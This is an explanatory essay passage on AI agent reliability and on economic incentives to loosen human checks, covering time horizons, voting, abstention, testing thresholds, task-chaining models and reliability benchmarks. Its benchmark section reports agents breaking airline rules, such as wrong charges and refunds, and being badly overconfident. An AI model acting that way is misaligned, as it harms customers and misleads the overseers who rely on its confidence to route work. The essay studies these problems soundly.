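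On these assumptions, Zhao found no clear evidence that the hazard falls. In METR's older data set, pairs of runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer one, they did so for three of five. When he kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models. A rising hazard could mean that mistakes compound, or that difficulty for the AI grows faster than the time a person needs. METR's data cannot show which, because nobody ran the same task at several lengths.

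The answer matters to a company that wants to split a long job into short ones. Suppose an agent starts fresh on each of ten equal parts and nobody checks its work in between. If the hazard is constant, splitting the job doesn't change the expected number of failures. If k is 2, roughly Zhao's typical estimate for leading models, splitting cuts that number to a tenth. If k is 0.6, the agent goes through the risky opening ten times, and the expected number of failures grows to about two and a half times what it was. It is safer to assume that short tasks help mainly because somebody can check them.

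### METR's horizons above 50%

METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success but not at 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend over time, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

A model's 80% horizon can still be much shorter than its 50% horizon. In Zhao's fits to METR's newer data, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 11 hours, and the slope of its curve implies an 80% horizon of about 68 minutes. GPT-5.2 has a 50% horizon of about 17 hours and an implied 80% horizon of just over two hours. The 80% horizon is therefore about a tenth of the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 and an eighth for GPT-5.2, while Ord's model would predict a third. Extending the Opus 4.6 curve to 99% gives a horizon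 of 20 seconds. That figure is hard to take literally, but it shows that a model with a long 50% horizon may be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks.

Even the 50% horizons are rough estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and the model had solved nearly the whole set. In May 2026, METR began warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

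The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though anything from no change to 50% longer remains possible. These errors are small compared with the gap between curves at 99%.

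Shorter tasks are not always easier for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI grows with the time a task takes a human, without assuming the shape of that relationship in advance. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and then rose steadily. An insurer that cuts a half-hour job to five minutes may gain very little reliability unless the five-minute job is also a simpler kind of work.

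METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's data with the lengths of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times too long.

On the other hand, an average can hide tasks that a model does very well. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gave GPT-5 only the tasks it always completes would get much better than 50% reliability. This is a strong mathematical argument for narrow deployment, but it depends on identifying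 those tasks in advance.

### Checkpoints

Companies can also make a model's work more dependable without improving the model, for example by checking the work partway through. Suppose a checker reviews each of the hundred steps in a claim, catches nine errors in ten, and has the agent redo those steps. At 99% reliability per step, this cuts the chance of an undetected error from 1% to about 0.1% per step and raises the chance that the whole claim is right from 37% to about 90%.

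Checks also save work, and they don't need to be frequent. If a perfect checker looks only at the finished claim, the agent has to start again after every failed attempt and takes an average of 273 steps to get one claim right. If the checker looks after every ten steps, the agent repeats only the last ten when a check fails, and the average falls to 111. Checking every step reduces it only to 101.

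This arithmetic assumes that the agent can undo a step, which may be impossible after it has sent a payment. It also assumes that the checker can recognize mistakes. Asking a model to check its own work is less dependable. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that prompting models to reconsider can make them change right answers to wrong ones, and recommends that evaluators count these changes as well as the corrections.

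### Voting among several attempts

Another method is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. If there are two possible answers, such as whether to approve a claim, and three independent attempts are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term covers three right answers, and the second covers the three ways to get exactly two. For any odd number m of attempts, the general formula is the sum of C(m, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(m − i) for every i from (m + 1)/2 to m, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of m.

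If each attempt is right 90% of the time, taking the majority answer of three attempts raises accuracy to 97.2%, and five attempts raise it to 99.1%. Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time.

The attempts may not fail independently, however. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of claims overall, but half of those errors come from a policy clause that it misreads every time. Three votes reduce the error rate to only 5.8%, compared with 2.8% if the errors were independent. Even a thousand votes could not bring it below 5%, because the model would misread the clause on every attempt.

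METR's data suggest that shared errors are common. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, so voting among its answers could not have produced a correct one on those tasks. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Using several different models might help more, but only if they make different mistakes.

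When a company can test whether an answer is right, it needs only one success among its attempts. If each of m independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^m, so a model that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Repeated attempts work well for a program that must pass a set of tests. They help much less with a claims decision, because nobody knows which of three answers is right until someone has investigated the claim. A company deciding claims needs something closer to pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. Under the same assumptions, this is p^k.

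### Abstention

With abstention, a company accepts more work for its staff in return for fewer AI errors. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, and its model sorts them by how confident it is. It gets 0.2% of the 7,000 clear claims wrong, 3% of the 2,000 middling ones and 20% of the 1,000 hard ones, which makes 274 errors in all. The insurer can then choose how much to give it:

| Claims the AI handles | Share handled | Errors | Error rate on the claims it handles |
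|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 274 | 2.7% |
| Clear and middling | 90% | 74 | 0.8% |
| Clear only | 70% | 14 | 0.2% |

The last column shows the probability of an error when the model's confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. As the threshold rises, each additional claim given to the clerks prevents fewer AI errors. When the insurer takes back the hard claims, it avoids one AI error for every five claims its clerks handle. For the middling claims, it avoids one for every 33. If the clerks get 5% of the hard claims wrong, the department still makes 124 errors, 50 of them human.

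Abstention reduces the error rate only if the model is more likely to be right when it is more confident. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the insurer could hand back half its claims and the error rate on the rest would stay at 2.7%. Shared errors are a particular problem because they can come with high confidence. Suppose the insurer in the example of the misread policy clause accepts an answer only when all three attempts agree. If errors were independent, the AI would handle 73% of claims and get about 0.1% of those wrong. With the misread clause, it would handle 86% and still get 5.8% of those wrong, because all three attempts make the same mistake.

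### Proof by testing

A company has to test a system to learn whether any of these measures has worked. If the system fails once in N trials on average, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − 1/N)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3N. So to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in N, a company needs about 3N trials without a failure. For a rate below 1 in 100, it needs 299 such trials.

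One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7N trials. A system has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. A claims assistant that makes one error in 2,000 claims is twice as good as a standard of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 claims without an error.

Small tests therefore provide little evidence of reliability. METR usually runs a model six times on each task. If the model succeeds all six times, its failure rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. GPT-5 may be very reliable on the tasks it always completed, but an insurer would want far more than six runs before letting it do them alone.

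Running enough trials is feasible for modest office work. An insurer could test a letter-drafting assistant on 3,000 old claims and, if it made no errors, show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Demonstrating Tegmark's figure for jet engines, less than one failure per million hours, would take 3 million failure-free hours, which a thousand engines could accumulate by running for 3,000 hours each.

At higher levels of reliability, testing becomes infeasible. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One failure in a billion hours is the kind of target that aviation sets for its most critical functions. Under the 3N rule, demonstrating that rate requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000. Engineers had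 hoped to reach such levels by having separately written programs vote on the output. Butler and Finelli replied that this relies on the programs failing independently, and that no feasible experiment could confirm their independence at such low rates.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To show that the cars were 20% safer than people, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

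Injuries are much more common than deaths, so by the same method a company needs only about 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that its cars match human drivers' injury rate. The same hundred cars could drive that far in about two months. A short test can therefore show whether a system makes frequent, minor mistakes, but not whether it makes rare, fatal ones. The company also needs new evidence for later versions of the software, unless it can show that its changes did not affect safety.

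### Why a narrow domain helps

The 3N rule covers only the kinds of cases in the test. Suppose an assistant has shown a failure rate below 0.1% on ordinary claims, but 1% of the claims it meets in use are of a kind that wasn't tested. If it gets all of those wrong, its overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1%. Testing more ordinary claims would not reduce the risk from the untested 1%.

In a narrow domain, testing on a random sample of past cases should leave only a small share of future cases uncovered, because this year's claims for dented cars, for example, will mostly resemble last year's. Nobody can draw such a sample of a general agent's future work. Testers could instead test each kind of work separately, but to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 they would need about 3,000 trials for each kind, or 150,000 for fifty kinds, and the agent could still be given a kind of work they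 hadn't tested.

A narrow system needs as many trials as a broad one to show that it meets a given standard. If it must fail less than once in a million cases, it needs 3 million trials. But limits on what a system can affect may allow a lower standard. If the worst thing an insurer's assistant can do is send a clerk a bad draft, one error in 1,000 may be acceptable, and the insurer can test for that with 3,000 old claims. If the same model could also send payments from the company's account, the insurer might reasonably demand fewer than one disastrous payment in 10 million, and testing for that would take 30 million trials.

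## Economic models of the pull toward autonomy

An insurer that limits its AI to drafting letters may soon compete with one that uses the same model to settle whole claims. Economists have begun to model what the cautious insurer gives up, and when a company trying to cut costs would drop its limits. Their models can show the direction of these incentives but are a poor guide to their strength, because the estimates depend on numbers the modellers had to assume.

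### Faster, and perhaps smarter

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern makes the best-known argument that limits on AI autonomy will not last. He expects agents to outcompete AI that only gives advice, because agents get more done and also become more intelligent.

The commercial half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Once engineers have sped up most of a process, the slowest remaining step limits the overall speed. If human approval takes half of a trading firm's time on each decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed. If an insurer's software spends 30 minutes on a claim and a clerk spends 10, infinitely fast software would cut the total from 40 minutes to 10. The insurer could then save more time only by removing the clerk, and it might accept an agent that is worse than the clerk in other ways.

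When people work with a computer, they can also become the weaker member of the team. In "advanced chess", players compete with computer help. Gwern describes how grandmasters in the late 1990s chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Chess suits machines unusually well because the board shows everything relevant, whereas a claims clerk may know something that is not in the file, such as which garage inflates its bills.

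This half of the argument weighs against supervising AI but hardly against restricting it to narrow tasks. High-speed trading programs act without waiting for human approval, yet their owners tightly restrict which actions they can take. An insurer could likewise let a small neural network estimate repair costs for dented car doors without approval, gaining speed while keeping the task narrow.

The other half of the argument is that an AI able to choose its data and computation will learn more from the same effort. For example, an image classifier trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn to answer "dog" every time, while one that can request more cat photos will not. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best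 tool, since an agent can choose to only answer questions. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and the proof doesn't establish how large the advantage is. He also grants that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

AlphaGo is a poor example for critics of narrow AI to cite, because it chose its own practice games but could act only on a Go board. Choosing training examples involves much less autonomy than running a claims department.

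A common reply is that a language model gets most of its ability from learning to predict a fixed collection of text, which involves no agency. For early chatbots, this training stage used nearly all the computing power, and a light second stage turned the model into a product. If most of the ability does come from the first stage, tools and agents are two specialised uses of the same underlying model, and a company that sticks to tools gives up little intelligence.

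Events have partly supported both sides. Laboratories have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that succeed. The Transcript Desk's interview with an OpenAI researcher, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, lists the spread of reinforcement learning into real-world work as one reason progress suddenly feels fast. Agents have also become ordinary products. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Deep Research, which searches the web repeatedly before writing a report. Google introduced it, and OpenAI and Anthropic quickly copied it.

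However, these agents run on the same kind of general model that answers questions in a chat window. An insurer can therefore buy a model that learned by acting and permit it only to draft letters. The insurer still gets the model's intelligence, but without the speed of an autonomous agent. The argument about learning matters more for a rule that would ban training agents.

### Why a company stops checking each step

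Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, explain how a company might hand over work that its own staff do better. In their model, work consists of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand, or the AI can do it and a person checks the result. The AI can also do several steps as a chain, with a person checking only the last. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain until it passes. When a check takes t minutes and the AI's chances of success on the n steps are q1 to qn, the chain uses an average of

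t / (q1 × q2 × … × qn)

minutes of a person's time. The AI's own time costs nothing, as under a flat subscription.

Suppose a claim has two steps, reading the policy (A) and pricing the repair (B). A check takes the clerk 10 minutes, and the AI gets each step right 90% of the time. The clerk can do A by hand in 8 minutes, which is faster than having the AI do it and checking the result, which takes 10 / 0.9 = 11.1 minutes on average. But if the clerk does A and the AI does B, the claim takes 8 + 11.1 = 19.1 minutes of the clerk's time, while if the AI does both and the clerk checks once at the end, it takes 10 / (0.9 × 0.9) = 12.3 minutes.

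The insurer saves almost 7 minutes by giving the AI the step that the clerk does better. It needs the check on B anyway, and adding A only makes that check fail a little more often. The saving grows with the length of the job. If a clerk could do every step by hand in 8 minutes, the options would be:

| Steps | Clerk does everything | AI at 90%, check after each step | AI at 90%, one check at the end | AI at 99%, one check at the end |
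|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 minutes | 22 minutes | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 40 minutes | 56 minutes | 17 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 10 | 80 minutes | 111 minutes | 29 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 20 | 160 minutes | 222 minutes | 82 minutes | 12 minutes |

With these numbers, an insurer that had to check every step of the AI's work would do better to use no AI at all. Some jobs still go faster with a check partway through. At 90% reliability, a twenty-step job takes 57 minutes with a check after every ten steps and 82 minutes with only a final check. But the best number of steps between checks grows quickly as the AI improves. A single final check is fastest for jobs of up to 13 steps at 90% reliability and up to 137 steps at 99%. Companies therefore have a reason to check less often as models improve.

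The earlier calculation of repeated work made frequent checks look more attractive because it counted the agent's steps and treated checks as free. Demirer and colleagues count the checks and treat the agent's steps as free, which is closer to the situation of a company whose clerks cost more than its software.

The gains can also arrive suddenly. In the ten-step job, no way of using AI is faster than the clerk working alone until the AI gets each step right about 75% of the time. At 80%, two chains of five steps cut the job from 80 minutes to 61, and at 90% a single chain cuts it to 29. Demirer and colleagues prove more generally that small improvements change little until they make a longer chain worthwhile. A company might therefore keep limits on AI that seem settled for years, then drop them within one budget cycle.

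The order of the steps also matters. In one of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. The company gives the AI both suitable steps if they are next to each other, but neither if the unsuitable steps separate them. A law that required a person to do a step in the middle of a process might therefore discourage automation of the steps before and after it, while a required signature at the end would not interrupt a chain of AI steps.

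### When the check misses something

All of these savings depend on checks catching every error. The model assumes they do, so it includes no cost for a bad result that gets through. In Demirer and colleagues' most striking example, the AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time. Chaining all three still takes 15.6 minutes, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to the worker or the AI, whichever does it better. But only about one attempt in four is right, so the worker has to reject the other three, and a tired worker might approve one of them.

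Suppose the clerk in the two-step example misses one failure in five. If the clerk does A without mistakes and the AI does B, about 2.2% of the claims that pass are wrong. If the AI does both steps, about 4.5% are wrong. The chain is still faster, but it doubles the error rate, and the company may not notice.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI could do with data on what people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for. They studied about 870 American occupations, whose tasks a language model put in order, and 525 business processes that practitioners had already written down in order. Uninterrupted runs of AI steps were short, averaging 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were longer than they would be if the AI steps were scattered at random.

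A task was also more likely to be done with AI if the task next to it was, by 4 to 6 percentage points after controlling for the type of occupation or task. That is a sizeable difference, since people used AI for only about 13% of the tasks. The prediction about order had less support, since business processes with scattered AI-suitable steps used less AI but occupations showed no clear effect.

The researchers describe these results as associations, and adjacent tasks may resemble each other in ways the controls missed. The data also don't show whether anyone checked the work between two AI steps, which is the behaviour the theory is about. Most of the data describe chatbot use from before agents could do jobs lasting a day. The model's logic is sound, but there is little evidence yet that companies behave as it predicts.

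### When checking costs more than doing

In the chaining model, a check takes the same time no matter how much work came before it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that checking will become the main cost. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making AI's work cheaper, but checking takes human time, and people don't get much faster. The amount of work AI can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can afford to verify.

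This may explain which products succeeded first. People can check a chat reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds, but not a year of claims decisions. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap both to automate and to verify the "Safe Industrial Zone", and work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Restricting AI to modest, checkable tasks amounts to staying in the first zone.

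They argue that companies will enter the second anyway, because a company that deploys unverified agents keeps the savings while customers and the public bear part of the risk. For example, an insurer might automate its refusals and save on staff even if many are wrong, because claimants pay for the mistakes.

Human oversight may also deteriorate. A senior clerk learns to spot a padded repair bill by handling thousands of simple claims, and if AI takes over those claims, nobody gets that practice. Experts also help train their replacements when they write down what they know. AI checkers used in place of human ones may have the same blind spots as the AI they check. If a model misreads a policy clause on every attempt, for example, its checker may misread it too.

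The argument is entirely theoretical, and it overstates the problem for routine work. An insurer can estimate how often its assistant makes mistakes by checking a random sample of its letters. A sample of 3,000 costs the same to check whether the assistant wrote 10,000 letters or 10 million. Catalini and colleagues have the strongest reason to worry about rare disasters and about work where nobody can recognise a mistake even after studying it, because sampling fails in those cases.

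### A price for staying with tools

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, estimates what a whole economy might lose by using AI only as a tool. It compares two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI assists people but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do any worker's or researcher's job, and companies can make as many copies of it as their computers can run.

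Output in Tool World is

K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65,

where K is physical capital, L is the number of human workers and A is the level of technology. In Agent World, L becomes L + ωN, where N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of people each one can replace. Research raises A, although each new idea is harder to find than the last. Tools make a human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. Agents become researchers themselves, each worth up to 20 people. Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges.

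Tool World grew by an average of 2.0% a year, barely above the 1.8% that the model projects for an economy without AI. Agent World grew by an average of 5.8%. The mean gap was 3.8 percentage points a year, and the median gap was 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large.

That average depends heavily on a few runs with explosive growth. A gap of 2.6 points a year is a better guide to the typical run. Compounded over 20 years, it makes an economy only about 65% larger, though that would still be an enormous sum to forgo. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

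Sytsma also calculates how much Tool World's other benefits, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth to make up for the lost output. Through 2045, they would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. The most cautious decision-makers need the least compensation, because they give little weight to a small chance of very high growth. If the growth gap continues after 2045, the range rises to 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

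Sytsma considers the threshold through 2045 fairly low, since preventing human extinction would be worth far more. For example, if a government valued avoiding a catastrophe at 100 times annual GDP, keeping to tools would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by at least 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. The model can't be used to estimate whether it would, because it assumes that Agent World's agents are safe and do what people want.

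A delay costs less than a permanent ban, but it is still expensive. In the median run, enabling agents to start multiplying one year earlier was worth about 60% of a year's GDP.

Most of the gap between the two worlds follows from how Sytsma defines them. Tool World has no AI labour, so its workforce can grow only as fast as its population, by 0.5% to 0.7% a year. He acknowledges that this makes Agent World's faster growth unsurprising. In the equations, tools also raise output only by helping researchers. If a drafting assistant let a clerk handle twice as many letters, the gain would not be directly included in the model.

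The study therefore gives a poor estimate of what Aguirre's or Tegmark's proposals would cost. Both would permit some systems that replace human labour, such as self-driving cars in Tegmark's case, whereas Tool World has none. Banning only systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent should cost less than Sytsma's figure, though the model can't show how much less.

One result does count against partial restriction. Growth in Agent World increased only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but rose sharply when they made up more than 90%. If that is right, most of the economic gain comes from handing almost all research to agents, which is what Aguirre most wants to prevent.

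### What produced the proofs of 2026

The year's most impressive research offers a test of Aguirre's claim that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by keeping to tools. In September 2026, AI settled a question that had been open for about 90 years by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system, and TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. The agents built on earlier human research, which Awan (2026) highlights in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*

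By contrast, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, was working with Claude when he found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

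The more famous result therefore came from a person directing an AI, which fits Aguirre's argument. But Claude is a general model, unlike AlphaFold, Tegmark's example of a tool, which can't help with prime numbers. Claude also worked with little supervision of individual steps. The proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify mathematics, so no one could have approved it line by line. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

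Whether these results would have been lost depends on the restriction. Confining every model to one domain would have ruled out Claude, although a specialised theorem-prover might have found the same proof. Requiring a person to approve each step would have ruled out both projects as they happened. Karnofsky's rule, under which AI produces answers and people decide what to do with them, would arguably have allowed both, since a proof has no effect until somebody uses it.

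The loss from waiting might also have been small in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still working through it. If it is correct, AI brought the result forward by very little. The same would be harder to say of the 706 significant results that, according to Williams, OpenAI released at once in October.

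Mathematics is also an unusually good place to let AI work alone. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Several independent Lean checkers still confirmed every step within about a day. This is the chaining model under ideal conditions, with a very long chain and one quick check that catches practically every error. Human time usually limits how much can be checked, but it didn't in this case.

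Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. A computer can't confirm that a claims decision was fair or that a drug is safe to take for ten years. Williams also raises the possibility that the ability to solve hard mathematical problems won't carry over to ordinary tasks such as planning a wedding. The proofs show that restricting autonomy can sacrifice a lot where checking takes little effort and is nearly perfect. They are much weaker evidence about what it sacrifices in other fields, where supporters of restriction have the better case.

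### What could hold companies back

Gwern concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or stop agent adoption. The imperfect-clerk example helps show when liability would be enough to do so. When the clerk misses one failure in five, letting the AI do both steps saves about 7 minutes per claim and adds about 23 wrong results per 1,000 claims. A cost-cutting insurer will keep the clerk on step A only if each wrong result costs it more than about five hours of a clerk's wages.

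A wrongly paid claim for a new car would easily cost more than that, but an underpayment of $40 that the customer never notices would cost the insurer nothing. Liability therefore protects people best against errors they can discover and prove. Aguirre's proposal for strict liability would make more of these errors expensive for the company that caused them.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken this effect. If an insurer's own liability policy covers AI errors at a flat premium, the insurer can remove the clerk and let the policy pay for the extra mistakes. If the policy excludes AI errors, the insurer pays for them itself and has a reason to keep the clerk. A premium that rises with the measured error rate would create a similar incentive, and it would favour narrow systems because their error rates are easier to measure.

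Insurers might also promote autonomy. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete by guaranteeing the results of AI work and covering the losses when it goes wrong, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". A hospital or bank that was afraid to use an agent might accept one with such a guarantee. This is a prediction, and the paper has no data on what such cover costs or excludes.

Failed projects can make companies more cautious, but perhaps not for long. In the ten-step job, a company whose AI gets each step right 70% of the time would lose money on any chain it tried, so it would be right to cancel the project. At 90%, the same project would cut the work by almost two-thirds. A cancelled project therefore shows that the AI was not reliable enough at the time, and a competitor could succeed with a better model a year later. A failure that harmed customers might keep companies cautious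 for longer if it led to a lawsuit or a new rule.

Customers' demand for dependability works in a similar way. Shahidi and colleagues don't expect people to insist on perfect AI agents, any more than they insist on perfect estate agents or brokers. People may even accept somewhat worse decisions if an agent saves them much effort. But they will want to know where it is likely to fail and who is to blame when it does. Shahidi and colleagues consider it unclear how much anyone will pay for an agent.

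A narrow product has an advantage because its seller can state what it does and how often it fails. That advantage shrinks as general agents improve. In the interview with Dubois, The Transcript Desk lists reliability as the threshold that made AI tools feel useful. Customers who wanted reliability may have bought narrow tools mainly because nothing more ambitious was reliable, and they could switch to agents once agents became reliable too.

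## Laboratory tests and controlled trials

An ideal experiment on restriction would give some insurers a model that could only draft letters, give others the same model as an agent that settled whole claims, and compare their mistakes after a year. Researchers have mostly run simpler tests, such as comparing how reliably the same models do different kinds of work, splitting one very large job into small pieces, and training models on a single subject to see what else changed. In Sweden, researchers have also tested a narrow medical system in a trial of about 106,000 women.

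### Four measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The results are relevant to co-author Narayanan's forecast that companies will adopt AI gradually because its reliability lags behind its capability.

Rabanser and colleagues tested each model on two benchmarks, τ-bench ("tau-bench") and GAIA. On τ-bench, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database under written rules. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. They also used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. People typically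 answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly. The airline tasks allow only a limited set of actions, while an agent answering a GAIA question may visit almost any website.

The researchers divided reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What it means | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent does the same thing each time | They ran every task five times |
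| Robustness | Small changes in conditions don't cause failures | They reworded the instructions, renamed data fields and interfered with a fifth of the agent's calls to other software |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence shows when it is likely to fail | After each task, they asked it for a confidence score from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | The agent rarely breaks rules, and the damage is small when it does | Another AI model audited the record of each run |

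Each task gets a score of (2p − 1)² for consistency of results, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that handles a refund correctly in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because the airline learns not to give it that kind of refund. The overall consistency score also reflects how much the agent's actions and costs varied between runs.

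Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. If an agent completes 80% of requests in formal English but 60% when customers type casually, it scores 0.75.

An agent's confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Its confidence *discriminates* if it is higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a manager decide which cases to give to a person. Abstention therefore depends on discrimination. The researchers measured each property separately and combined them in a Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (0 or 1).

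The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the violations. The researchers left it out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because rare disasters barely lower an average. An agent that committed the worst kind of violation once in a hundred tasks would still score 0.99 for safety.

### Two years of progress

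Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

Agents that could complete a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the researchers had turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to do the same job. Most agents still performed well when other software failed or changed its data format, but many had trouble with reworded instructions. Rewording lowered the leading models' performance only slightly on the airline tasks but caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA.

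Rabanser and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this difference. When a customer asks to cancel a flight, the agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, no matter how the request is worded, so a slight misunderstanding may do no harm. On the open internet, the same misunderstanding can lead the agent to run a different search, and each later step takes it further from the answer. Supporters of restriction would expect this kind of benefit from a bounded task.

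But the comparison cannot show that the bounded task caused the improvement. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, subject, scoring and the software that connects the model to its tools, and the researchers acknowledge that any of these could explain the gap. The consistency score also rises automatically as accuracy approaches 100%. If an agent went from succeeding half the time on every task to succeeding 90% of the time, its consistency score would rise from 0 to 0.64. If models' accuracy improved more on the airline tasks, their consistency would have risen more there as well.

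All the agents were severely overconfident on the airline tasks, and for most models, picking the cases with the highest confidence worked no better than picking at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, by contrast, most models could raise their accuracy somewhat by skipping the questions they were unsure about. Restricting an agent to a structured task may therefore make it more consistent without making it better at recognising its own mistakes. An airline would need some other way to decide which requests go to a person, such as sending staff every refund above a certain amount. Starting with money is sensible because wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model.

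Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared kinds of work more fairly. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks for each combination of subject and length. The shortest tasks would take a person up to five minutes and the longest at least two hours. Models received partial credit for the parts they completed. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

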